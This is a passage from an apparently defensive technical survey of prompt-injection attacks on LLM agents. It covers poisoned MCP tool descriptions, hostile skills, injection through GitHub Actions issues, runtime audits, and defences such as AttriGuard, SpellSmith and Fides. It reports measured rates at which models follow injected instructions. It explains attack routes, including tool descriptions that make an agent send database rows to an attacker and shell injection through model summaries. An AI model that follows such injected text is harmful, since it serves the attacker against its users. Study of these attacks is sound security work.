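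Replays that agree with each other can therefore still misrepresent the original run. A sensible control is to replay the run with the suspect source left in place. If the call disappears in that replay too, its absence from the replay without the source is not evidence that the source caused it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want claims about why an agent acted to be based on an executed replay, or on a method validated against such replays. NeuroTaint's counterfactual test does not yet meet that standard. Its answers match the intended design of the scenarios in 37 of 40 cases, but nobody has checked them by removing the source and rerunning the agent.

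### Testing a call before it runs

*AttriGuard* does run the agent again, and does so before a tool call takes effect. At each step, it follows this procedure:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. AttriGuard has a language model rewrite the outside text the agent has read, to make it less like a command. It turns structured data into prose and direct orders into statements about what the text says. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for an action.
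3. The agent receives the user's request, its own past actions and the rewritten text, and proposes its next step again.
4. If it proposes an equivalent call, the program runs the original one. Otherwise AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to keep to the user's task.

AttriGuard keeps the past actions fixed, which prevents small differences from building up over a long task. It rewrites outside text instead of deleting it, so an agent asked to summarise a page still has the facts. It rewrites all of this text at once, so an attacker gains less by planting the same instruction twice.

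The AttriGuard team define the influence of outside text on a call as:

control effect = log p − log p₀

p is the probability of the call with the original text, and p₀ is its probability when the agent can still use the text as information but not as instructions. If p is 0.9, the effect is about 4.5 when p₀ is 0.01 and 0.12 when p₀ is 0.8. Commercial models do not expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a single replay as a rough substitute. It first checks whether the replay contains a call to the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, it uses a second model to check whether the call still serves the user's task.

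The team tested AttriGuard on 882 attacks from AgentDojo. In the main comparison, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, none of four standard types of attack succeeded. When there was no attack, Llama completed 54% of its tasks with AttriGuard and 60% without it, while Gemini completed 67% with it and 58% without it. The extra run roughly doubles the number of tokens the agent uses.

The team also tested AttriGuard on 61 cases against an automated attacker that knew how the defence worked and could revise its text up to 200 times per case. The attacker succeeded in four cases on Gemini and six on Llama. In every successful case, the goal was to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker needed only to mention that more information was available there, which made visiting the site look like a useful step in the user's task. AttriGuard had little to weaken because the text contained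 no command.

Random variation causes the opposite error, in which AttriGuard blocks a legitimate call. The team still saw differences between runs at temperature zero. Llama's success rate fell by roughly 20% on travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls. The risk grows with the number of calls, so if each legitimate call had a 2% chance of failing the test, a task with 18 calls would have about a 30% chance of at least one wrong block. The team suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious call in such cases.

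*AgentSentry* (2026) describes a related test that hides the user's request and checks whether the outside text still steers the agent. The test replays stored tool results and executes none of the calls the agent proposes, so it has no outside effects.

AttriGuard excludes attacks in which the user has told the agent to follow instructions in outside text. If a user asks an agent to complete every task in a shared file, an attacker can add a task to the file. The agent may propose the same action after AttriGuard has rewritten the file, because the user's request calls for it. If an employee tells the ticket assistant to carry out every request in a ticket, a replay could show that the ticket led to a refund, but not whether the employee meant to allow one.

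## What changes when tools and workflows come from outside the program?

Suppose the developer of the ticket assistant moves the database call to an outside MCP server and adds a second server that translates tickets. The program no longer contains the sink at line 9, because the query now runs in the server's code. It also has a new source, because each server sends a description of its tools, which the program adds to the prompt. An analyser that reads only the ticket assistant's own code would miss both the sink and the new source.

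Skills and build systems leave similar gaps. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that a user installs for an agent. A build system runs automated jobs on a code repository, and some of these jobs now start an agent when a stranger posts a bug report. In both cases, part of the path from the attacker to the tool call is in an instruction file or a workflow configuration.

### Tool descriptions as a source

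*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three places where an MCP server's text reaches the model. The model reads the tool's description when it plans, the notes in the argument schema when it fills in arguments, and the tool's response after the call.

A hostile tool description can influence a task even if the agent never calls the tool, whereas a hostile response requires a call. In the ticket assistant, text in the translator's description could lead the model to query the database and send the rows to the translator. According to *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026), one untrusted server can trigger calls to trusted tools in this way.

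*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares a tool description to a retrieved document, since both occupy the same position in the model's context. But a tool description is in the context from the start of every run, and a server can change it after review.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran a malicious server beside a legitimate one and tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using 11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain API. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests. Most of these counted as successes because the framework had sent out the attacker's tool call. A secret verifiably reached the attacker in 12% of the successes, or just under 3% of all tests.

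Resistance to the attacks came almost entirely from the models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while the rates for nine of the frameworks fell between 23% and 26%. The researchers found no deliberate check on descriptions in any framework's code. They sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all five.

An analyser can mark descriptions as a source, but their text usually arrives only when the program runs. Scanning that text for suspicious patterns helps only partly. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

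### Skills that contain part of the program in English

A skill's main file holds a name and description, which stay in the agent's context, and instructions, which the agent loads when a task needs them. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill whose instructions tell the agent to run commands found on a web page. The skill's scripts may contain no dangerous call, because the agent's own shell tool runs the commands. The page is the source and the shell is the sink, but only an English sentence in the instructions connects them. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) therefore includes metadata, instructions, scripts and referenced files in the material to analyse.

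Gandhi and colleagues check a skill's scripts with data-flow rules and its instructions with a language model. They scanned 1,587 skills from 75 popular repositories, and three analysts confirmed 53 of the 59 findings. These were mostly mistakes by the skills' writers, not planted attacks.

Their scanner also looks for dangerous combinations of skills. For example, one skill may back up a user's access keys to a shared folder, and another may upload recent files from that folder with a bug report. On a benchmark of skill sets, fixed rules found 146 of 267 risky combinations (55%) with no false alarms. Recall rose to 99% when a language model also proposed connections based on the instructions, then fell to 95% after a final validation step. Among the 1,587 real skills, the scanner found only two such combinations.

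Static analysis without a language model does much worse on instructions. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen and Ji (2026) tested one such tool on deliberately hostile skills. It detected 93% of data theft but only 42% of prompt injection in natural language, and it missed every attack that used common shell commands to destroy data on the host machine.

### Two directions through an MCP server

If a server's code is public, an analyser can look for the missing sink there. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) built MCP-BiFlow, described in *Unsafe by Flow*, to do this for servers written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They assume that the server's developer is honest and that the attacker can only supply input or control content the server retrieves, such as a web page.

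The first difficulty is finding where input enters. A server may register a tool in one file and choose the function that implements it in another, often through one handler that receives every call and branches on the tool's name. MCP-BiFlow recognises 10 ways of registering a tool and 16 ways of routing a call. It analyses each tool separately, so taint from one tool does not spread to others that share the handler.

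It then looks for flows in both directions across the boundary between the server and its client. For a tool that fetches a web page, these are:

| Direction | Source | Sink |
|---|---|---|
| Into the server | The arguments of the tool call | A sensitive operation, here a request to the address in the arguments |
| Out of the server | Content from elsewhere, here the text of the page | The value that the tool returns |

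The second row departs further from ordinary taint analysis, which would not usually treat returning a value as dangerous. It can be dangerous here because a model may act on the value. In CVE-2025-53355, for instance, one tool can return text from a Kubernetes cluster's logs, and that text can influence a later tool call that runs a command.

MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities. The best competing tool, MCPScan, found 11, although some cases were outside its scope. Snyk Code found 10, Semgrep eight and CodeQL one. The test contains only vulnerable servers, so it does not measure false alarms.

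MCP-BiFlow then scanned 15,452 server repositories and produced 549 groups of possible findings. Manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. Of those paths, 111 led to code execution. One text-editing server built a shell command from a file path and checked only that the path was absolute, so the path could still contain shell syntax. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found a similar pattern in 24 disclosed flaws, most of them command injection, path traversal or remote code execution.

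All 118 paths end in code execution, a database query or a web request, which are familiar sinks. The study is therefore strong evidence that servers mishandle dangerous input, but it does not count cases in which returned text changed what a model did. Whether that happens depends on the client's model and its other tools, so it cannot be determined from the server's code alone. A tool that fetches web pages has to return outside text, so the flow of that text to the client is not by itself a bug that the tool's developer can fix.

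MCP-BiFlow does not cover hostile tool descriptions, which Shaikh and Montaruli tested, unless their text reaches executable code.

### Issues and pull requests that reach an agent

In GitHub Actions, GitHub's build system, a workflow file lists the events that start a job and the steps the job runs. A step can use a reusable component, called an action, and some actions run a language model or an agent. On a public repository, almost anyone can open an issue to report a bug, and many workflows copy the issue's title and body into a prompt. The workflow may have permission to change the repository even though the issue's author does not.

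Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, built a static analyser, TaintAWI, for this problem. It turns each workflow file into a graph of event fields, prompts, outputs and scripts. Its sources are texts that outsiders can write, including issues, pull requests, comments and branch names. It looks for two kinds of path:

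- In a prompt-to-agent path, outside text reaches the prompt of an agent that can use tools. The prompt itself counts as the sink, because the tool calls happen inside the action.
- In a prompt-to-script path, outside text reaches a model's prompt, and a later script uses the model's output. TaintAWI assumes that a tainted prompt taints the whole output.

A workflow in the repository of OpenAI's Codex coding agent contained both. It asked the agent to choose labels for each new issue and passed the answer to a second job, which applied the labels. The action had a setting to restrict who could start the agent, but the workflow allowed everyone.

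GitHub's own template for summarising new issues had a more dangerous flaw. It placed the model's summary between single quotation marks in a shell command. GitHub inserts the summary before the shell reads the command, so a quotation mark in the summary could close the quoted string early and let the shell run the rest as commands. The script also had access to a token with permission to change issues. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary as a variable, but TaintAWI found 93 workflows that still used the older version.

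Across 13,392 workflows, TaintAWI reported 519 vulnerabilities. The researchers reviewed every report and judged 496 exploitable, of which 343 were previously unknown. They received 26 responses from maintainers, who accepted or fixed the problem in 24 cases. The harm varies widely. In some exploitable cases an outsider can influence a label, and in others an outsider can run commands.

Access checks made a large difference. Before accounting for them, TaintAWI found a path from outside text to a sink in 881 workflows, but 362 had an effective check on who could start the job or the agent. Anthropic's `claude-code-action`, which has built-in access controls, appeared in 5,212 workflows and accounted for 13 of the confirmed cases. The simpler `ai-inference` action, which has no such controls, appeared in 795 workflows and accounted for 393. The two actions do different jobs, so access controls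 may not explain the whole gap.

TaintAWI does not treat an instruction such as "ignore prompt injection attempts" as a sanitizer, because the model reads it in the same context as the attacker's text. Many developers still set limits in natural language. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports that 76.7% of the GitHub agentic workflows it studied had instructions that set the scope of the agent's work.

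Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text through a restricted command. This keeps the text out of the developer's instructions, but the model still reads it as a tool result. The workflow file would no longer contain a flow from the issue's text to the prompt, so TaintAWI would probably report nothing even if an injection still worked. TaintAWI can also miss flows through unfamiliar actions or scripts in other files.

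### The software around a local agent

Personal assistants such as OpenClaw run on the user's own machine. AgentFlow leaves out finished products of this kind, and a scan of their skills or servers doesn't cover the software that loads them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, audited this layer, which they call the agent runtime. They are a different team from the one that built Agent Audit. Their tool, ClawAudit, checks five boundaries:

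| What crosses the boundary | Sinks |
|---|---|
| Text that enters a prompt or memory | The code that builds prompts or writes memories |
| Arguments for an operation | Shell commands, code execution and the loading of skills |
| Actions on the machine's resources | File operations and sandbox settings |
| Data that leaves the agent | Web requests, logs and error messages |
| Requests from a caller | Functions that handle requests or install skills |

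The first boundary adds an unusual source, the path of the user's working folder. One rule flags code that inserts this path into the system prompt without sanitizing it. A folder name can contain line breaks and other special characters, so someone who supplies a project folder may be able to add instructions to the prompt.

ClawAudit consists of 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries. A typical rule looks for a risky operation on a variable with a suspicious name, in a function that contains no recognised check. Most of the rules and queries do not trace data from an attacker to a sink.

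The team collected 446 security advisories about OpenClaw. They wrote the rules using the 229 published before April 2026 and tested them on the 217 published later. On the later group, the new rules raised Semgrep's recall from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. The team measured recall leniently, counting any alert in a file that the repair changed as a detection, even if the alert concerned a different problem. Many of the advisories also have little to do with prompt injection, and the largest group, with 77 cases, is authorisation bypass.

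On OpenClaw's code from June 2026, each set of rules produced about 3,500 to 3,750 findings. A reviewer checked 50 and judged six correct, a precision of 12%. The precision across all findings may be lower, because the sample was spread across the rules and included no correct findings from the rules that produced the most. A correct finding shows only that the code matches the risky pattern, not that an attacker can exploit it.

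ClawAudit also has difficulty detecting flaws that leave no visible trace in the code. If a list of forbidden commands is missing an entry, the code that checks the list can look normal. OpenClaw's failure to recognise BusyBox as a wrapper was a similar problem. ClawAudit's rules have been tested only on OpenClaw, so it is unclear how well they would work on other agents.

### Security constraints in tool descriptions

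Someone who uses a vulnerable outside server may have to wait for its developer to repair it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 server vulnerabilities and found that repairs took 37 days on average and changed about 200 lines of code. Four of the 41 repaired vulnerabilities were still exploitable.

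They propose changing the tool's description instead. Of the 1,856 tool descriptions they collected, only 7% contained any security guidance. Their system, SpellSmith, works in three steps:

1. It uses the tool's name, description and argument schema to estimate which sensitive operation the tool performs, which arguments an attacker might control, and what type of flaw could result.
2. It adds these risks to the description, along with requests the model should refuse and checks it should make.
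3. Before a call runs, it asks the model to compare the planned call with the user's request and the tool's purpose. The model can then revise or refuse the call.

For the ticket assistant's database tool, the new description might include a warning that `sql` can contain an attacker's text and an instruction for the model to refuse queries that delete data. Here, the source is the user's input, and the sink is an operation inferred from the description. The added boundary is the point where the model decides whether to send the call.

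Shi and colleagues tested SpellSmith with GPT-4o on 792 hostile prompts aimed at known flaws. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Warning in the description | Without the review in step 3 | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 3.2% |
| A general warning about injection | 28.4% | 1.5% |
| A warning about the wrong type of flaw | 12.8% | 0.5% |
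| A warning about the risk SpellSmith identified | 9.1% | 0.1% |

Identifying the right risk accounts for only a small part of this large reduction. A warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well, so the added text may mainly make the model more cautious. The review alone also did better than the best description alone. A model that refused every call would score perfectly on this test, and Shi and colleagues report no results for legitimate requests, so it is unclear how many useful calls the more cautious model would refuse.

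The main objection to SpellSmith is that it depends on the model to obey its warning. The server's code still accepts the dangerous argument, so an attack that persuades the model to ignore the warning still works. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes made the attacker's call even after identifying a hostile description as a prompt injection.

SpellSmith's test also assumes that servers are trustworthy and that the attacker works through the user's input. It does not cover hostile text from a web page, or a second server's description that contradicts the warning. SpellSmith cannot confirm what it infers about a tool, because it does not examine the server's code. It may be useful while a repair is pending, but an analyser that accepted the new description as a sanitizer would wrongly mark the vulnerable path as safe.

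## How often is a reported path a real vulnerability?

An analyser's report on line 9 of the ticket assistant could support any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. A dangerous operation exists. Line 9 sends a query to the database.
2. Untrusted data may reach it. A customer's ticket enters the prompt, and the model then writes the query.
3. No adequate guard stands in the way. Nothing checks the query between lines 8 and 9.
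4. An attacker can exploit it in deployment. A company runs the program, the database connection has rights worth abusing, and the model writes the query the attacker wants.

An analyser can look for the operation, the path and the guard in the source code. Whether an attacker can exploit the path also depends on who can get text to the program, what permissions the program runs with and how the model responds to hostile text.

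*Beyond Predefined Sinks*, published in October 2026, has the most useful evidence on how often a reported path is a real vulnerability. It introduces AgentSecGraph, a static analyser that treats a dangerous operation as a place to start looking for a vulnerability, not as a vulnerability in itself.

### Three tools, one command

The paper's opening example has three agent tools that contain the same command-execution call. In simplified Python, they might look like this:

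```
@tool
def run_a(command):
    shell(command)

@tool
def run_b(command):
    command = "git status"
    shell(command)

@tool
def run_c(command):
    if command in ALLOWED:
        shell(command)
```

A scanner that only searches for shell calls reports all three. But `run_b` replaces whatever the model supplied with a fixed command, so an attacker can only make the program run `git status`. In `run_c`, the model's command reaches the shell only if it is on a list. Whether that check is enough depends on what the list contains, as the flaw in OpenClaw's approval list showed. `run_a` has no check at all, though it may still be harmless if the program runs in a container with nothing worth stealing.

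AgentSecGraph gives each dangerous operation o a security-context record:

C(o) = ⟨R, S, D, T, P, G, E⟩

| Field | What it records | Entry for `run_c` |
|---|---|---|
| R, agent relevance | Whether the operation belongs to something an agent can use | Yes, `@tool` registers the function |
| S, source | Where the value comes from | The parameter `command` |
| D, dependency | How the value reaches the operation | `command` passes straight to `shell` |
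| T, trust boundary | Whether a less trusted value enters a more privileged place | From the model to the local machine |
| P, privilege | The operation's rights, if the code states them | Unknown |
| G, guard | Anything that looks like a check | The comparison with `ALLOWED` |
| E, effect | The kind of effect the operation has | Starts a process |

To fill in the dependency, the analyser traces the operation's arguments backwards through assignments and parameters. In `run_b` the trace ends at the fixed command, so there is no dependency on the model. The tracing is local and can lose a value that passes through several functions. It is also weaker for JavaScript and TypeScript than for Python.

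An entry under G means that the code contains a possible guard, such as a list of permitted values, a path restriction or a login check, but the guard may not work.

### From 23,866 operations to a handful of vulnerabilities

The study ran AgentSecGraph on 67 public repositories of agent software. The tool found 23,866 candidate operations in 65 of them, an average of 367 per repository. For 9,821 candidates (41.15%), it found evidence that data from a source may reach the operation. It found possible guards for 3,075 of all candidates (12.88%).

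The paper does not report how many candidates have both. Even if every guard belonged to an operation with a dependency, 6,746 operations would have a dependency and no visible guard, or about 100 per repository. Most of these are probably not vulnerabilities. About 71% of the dependencies concern reading or writing files, which is often what the agent is for. A coding agent, for example, has to let the model choose what to write.

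The 41% also warrants caution because the analyser recognised a construct from an agent framework, such as a tool registration, for only 749 candidates. At least 92% of the dependencies therefore lack that evidence, which makes it less certain that a model or an outsider supplies the value. The record's seven fields also provide less information than their number suggests. The counts for source, dependency and trust boundary are identical in every category of operation, so the paper does not treat them as independent findings. The privilege field was always empty, and the type of operation determines the effect.

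The guard figure is even harder to interpret. The other 87% of candidates may include operations protected in another file or outside the code, such as by a restricted database account. The graph also looks the same whether someone has confirmed that there is no guard or the analyser has failed to recognise one, so it cannot establish the third claim, that a guard is absent.

The paper shows the effect of this gap in a small comparison across nine cases. The full record kept 91.1% of the relevant context, compared with 40% for a simplified graph and 20% for the operation alone. The missing 8.9% comes from four cases in which reviewers had confirmed that there was no guard. The other two scores follow from the design, because each case has five elements, of which the simplified graph keeps two and the operation alone keeps one. The simplified graph also leaves out data flow and policies, which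 AgentFlow's graph includes, so the 40% does not measure AgentFlow.

The study reproduced 22 security-sensitive behaviours in 13 repositories to find out what happens when the code runs. Some tests ran the operation in isolation. Others replaced the dangerous call with a harmless stand-in, or paired an attack with the defence meant to stop it. One behaviour was a confirmed vulnerability, one was pending disclosure, and 20 were guarded. The study's definition of "guarded" also covers limits on how people use the software, so it does not always mean that the code contains a check.

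Finding one vulnerability among 22 reproduced behaviours is good evidence that a reproducible path to a dangerous operation need not be a vulnerability, but poor evidence of how often it is one. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 23%, and this sample was not random. Preliminary judgements from five language models helped to decide which candidates people inspected first, which might favour dangerous-looking cases. Behaviours were included only if they could be reproduced, which might favour code that is easy to run. Multiplying 23,866 by one in 22, which gives roughly 1,100, would therefore not be a meaningful estimate of the number of vulnerabilities.

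The verdict "guarded" is also provisional because it applies only to the conditions tested. AnyNode's list of forbidden names looked like a guard until researchers found a method missing from it.

The opposite mistake is to treat every unguarded operation as a flaw. One of the nine cases in the comparison, a server called `winremote-mcp`, executes shell commands with no confirmed guard, but the paper does not claim that this is a vulnerability. If the server exists to control a Windows computer remotely, as its name suggests, running commands is its purpose. Whether it is vulnerable then depends on whether anyone other than the owner can get a command to it.

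### What each tool counts as a hit

The other detection tools also stop at different points between the first claim and the fourth:

| Tool | What counts as a hit | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | A call chain from a framework function to code execution | Exploited 44 of 51 chains, then 17 of 51 deployed applications |
| AgentFuzz | A test value that arrives at a sink in a running agent | Repeated all 34 attacks with a harmful value |
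| TaintP2X | A path from model output to a sink, with a controllable prompt and no adequate sanitizer | Judged 78 of 114 reports real |
| Agent Audit | A risky flow or setting with a high enough confidence score | Compared reports with 42 flaws in its own benchmark |
| AgentFlow | A graph path from a prompt to a sensitive tool | Read the code for 100 reports and accepted 73 |
| AgentLens | A test task that makes a running agent do something unsafe | Ran the agents and had experts review the results |
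| ChainFuzzer | Test data that reaches the last tool in a chain | Monitored the sink in running agents |
| NeuroTaint | Outside text that influenced a sensitive call in a log | Compared results with the intended flows in 400 scenarios |
| MCP-BiFlow | A dangerous flow into or out of an MCP server | Reviewed 549 groups of findings and confirmed 118 paths |
| TaintAWI | Outside text that reaches an agent or script past the access checks | Reviewed all 519 reports and judged 496 exploitable |
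| ClawAudit | Code that matches a risky pattern | Reviewed 50 findings and accepted six |
| AgentSecGraph | A dangerous operation, with evidence about its path and guards | Reproduced 22 behaviours, one of them a confirmed vulnerability |

The share of reports confirmed on checking ranges from 12% for ClawAudit to 100% for AgentFuzz, but the figures are not directly comparable. ClawAudit's reviewer only had to confirm a risky pattern, whereas AgentFlow's reviewers also considered whether the tool could do harm. AgentFuzz reports a case only after its test value reaches the sink, so most doubtful cases are never reported.

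A tool that requires more evidence before reporting a path will usually have higher precision but cover fewer programs. A developer with time to check ten reports could reasonably choose that tool, while a researcher who wants to know how widespread a pattern is could reasonably choose one that covers more programs.

Of the tools in the table, only LLMSmith was tested on applications that other people had deployed. The attacks by AgentFuzz, AgentLens and ChainFuzzer succeeded on copies the researchers had set up themselves. A real installation may have a firewall, a restricted account or a different model, any of which could make the same attack fail.

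### How often do current models follow an injection?

The tool-poisoning tests by Shaikh and Montaruli showed that the choice of model alone can decide whether an attack works. A path that ChainFuzzer confirmed with GPT-5.1 as the agent's model might therefore not be exploitable in the same program with a more resistant model.

The most detailed recent figures are in the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. All the tests concern indirect injection:

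| Setting | Attacks | Success rate per attempt | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 mixed scenarios | 1,804 fixed attacks that had worked across several models | 0.1% | Not reported |
| 40 coding scenarios | An automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| The same 40 coding scenarios | A stronger version of that attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| 14 scenarios using a graphical interface | An automated attacker optimised on the same scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
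| 110 browser scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |

The extra safeguards are probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, the safeguards also included a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

The fixed attacks come from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The attacks try to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or destroying files. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases overall and in none of those involving ordinary tool use. Among other developers' models, the most resistant was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is inexact because Gray Swan tested Claude with its standard classifiers but without its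 injection probes, while Anthropic understands that the other models ran on their public services, which may have had their own safeguards.

The coding results show how much the rate depends on the attacker. In the same 40 scenarios, Claude Opus 5 followed 2.68% of the injections from the first automated attacker and 90.93% of those from a stronger one, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, because a real attacker usually can't train on the target and risks detection with every attempt. The higher rate therefore doesn't predict what would happen to an ordinary user, although the lower rate alone would have understated how often the model follows injections from a better attacker.

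An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success by the 200th would be almost certain. Attacks probably succeeded easily in some scenarios and failed repeatedly in others, so an average can hide a few tasks in which an attack nearly always works.

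Less detail is available for other recent models. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, so about one in 35 succeeded. That figure cannot be ranked against Anthropic's without knowing the number of attempts and the attacker's ability to adapt. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, in long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

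These rates also go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, about two months after the tests appeared (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Why a low rate does not remove the flaw

If the ticket assistant used a model that followed the instructions in only one hostile ticket in 1,000, the risk from any one ticket would be much lower. That is a good reason to first fix the same flaw in a program whose model follows such instructions more often. But line 9 would still run any query the model wrote.

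An attacker can also try more than once. If each ticket had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tickets worked would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Repeated attempts on one program are not fully independent, so the real figure would probably be lower. The attacker could instead spread the attempts over many targets. Anthropic gives the example of a single hostile email sent to the inboxes of a thousand users, where their agents will read it.

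The model behind a program can change without any change to the program. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that passes some requests related to cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, the classifier passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 handled. Opus 4.8 appears to have followed roughly nine in ten of the injections it received. Fable 5.1 followed none in the 2,826 requests it answered itself.

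That last result offers limited reassurance because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks. Nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have handled those requests. The practical difficulty for developers is that a program can request one model and receive an answer from another with very different resistance.

Low rates of indirect injection are also weak evidence about attacks by malicious users, who are the attackers in most of the documented CVEs. An employee can ask the ticket assistant directly for customers' payment records, without hiding an instruction in someone else's text. The request looks like the assistant's normal work, and nothing in the model's input shows that the employee's account lacks access unless the program supplies that information.

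OpenAI's figure for direct injection, 99.99% according to Cross, concerns attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. It would be relevant if the developer's prompt prohibited queries about payments. The ticket assistant's prompt has no such rule, so a model with a perfect score on both tests could still write the employee's query, and line 9 would run it.

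## Which defences follow from the analysis?

The sink is the most dependable place to stop a prompt-to-tool injection, because a check there works whatever the model writes, even if the user is malicious. Defences that act earlier on the path, such as Fides and CaMeL, generally trust the user's request and protect it only from outside text.

### Fixes at the sink

The first fix for the ticket assistant is a database account with fewer rights. A read-only account like the one Pedro and colleagues described still exposes every customer's records, but some databases can also restrict which rows an account can read, so that a query for all customers returns only those the current employee may see. The employee's identity must come from the login rather than from a session setting that SQL can change, because the model's query could change that setting.

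A file tool has to resolve the path, including any symbolic links (files that point to another location), before checking that the result lies inside the permitted directory. gpt-engineer had these two steps in the wrong order. Comparing only the first characters of the path is not enough, because `/work-old` also begins with `/work`.

An allowlist permits only the tool actions it lists. It is safer than a list of forbidden items, such as the one in AnyNode, because a forgotten entry blocks something useful instead of allowing something harmful. An allowlist of commands has to cover arguments as well as program names, since many ordinary programs can start other programs.

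Vanna runs Python that a model writes. Nobody can list all the safe forms of such code, so it needs to run in a sandbox, such as a container with no network access, credentials or host files. Restrictions inside Python are weaker, and LLMSmith demonstrates an escape from the one in PandasAI.

| Fix | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Restricted database rights | Misuse of any row the account may read, and hostile text in those rows, which re-enters the prompt |
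| Path check after resolving | Harmful content in a permitted file, such as a script that a developer later runs |
| Allowlist | Permitted actions that serve the attacker, including sending data to a permitted address |
| Sandbox | Misuse of the data inside it, and false results that return to the model |

All four fixes also still let an attacker influence which permitted action the assistant takes. If the assistant is allowed to issue refunds and a hostile ticket leads it to refund a customer, the call looks normal. A defence can stop that call only if it tracks which input led to it.

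### Labels, and why they spread

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and combines them whenever the program combines the data. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Suppose the ticket assistant can also read payment records and send email, and an employee named Ana uses it:

| Text in the model's context | Integrity | Permitted readers |
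|---|---|---|
| Ana's question | Trusted | Everyone |
| The customer's ticket | Untrusted | Ana, Ben and the customer |
| A payment record | Trusted | Ana and Ben |
| All three together | Untrusted | Ana and Ben |

The combined text is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people allowed to read every part may read it. A policy then checks each tool call. One rule allows a sensitive call only if it comes from trusted data. Another allows an email only if every recipient is a permitted reader. An email to the customer breaks both rules. An email to Ben satisfies the second rule but breaks the first, because the ticket might have prompted it.

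The first rule leads to the taint explosion that Štorek and colleagues describe. Once the ticket is in the context, every later call counts as untrusted, even one that Ana explicitly requested. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this label creep. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* tested a plain GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo without attacks. The policy reduced task completion from 93% to 20% on the Slack tasks and from 99% to 38% on the banking tasks.

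### Fides hides untrusted text

Fides limits label creep by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, Fides stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. If Ana asks the assistant to send the ticket to Ben, the model can request an email to Ben with the variable as its body. Fides inserts the text just before the call runs. The choice of tool and recipient depends only on Ana's request, so a policy can allow the call even though the body is untrusted.

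Some tasks require a decision based on the hidden text. If Ana asks for a calendar entry whenever a customer wants a meeting, the planning model's next step depends on whether the ticket contains such a request. Fides can put the question to a second, isolated model that has no tools and can only answer yes or no. The planning model then receives one bit of untrusted information, which is too little to carry an instruction. The customer still controls that bit, so the method's safety depends on which action follows a "yes". If the isolated model is used to write a summary, an instruction in the ticket can also make it write a false one.

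In the Fides paper's tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a plain agent and none succeeded against Fides with its policies. Without the policies, Fides still allowed 21, so hiding text alone was not enough. Fides with policies completed about 50% of tasks, averaged over the four groups of tasks, compared with 42% for a plain agent under the same policies and 84% for a plain agent with none. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, made better use of the variables, and Fides's lead over the plain agent with policies grew to 16 percentage points.

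The perfect security score depends partly on the team's labels, which marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A developer doesn't have a list of attacks to work from and may trust a field that an attacker can write to. The formal guarantee is also narrower than the test result, because Fides enforces explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls.

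### CaMeL turns the request into code

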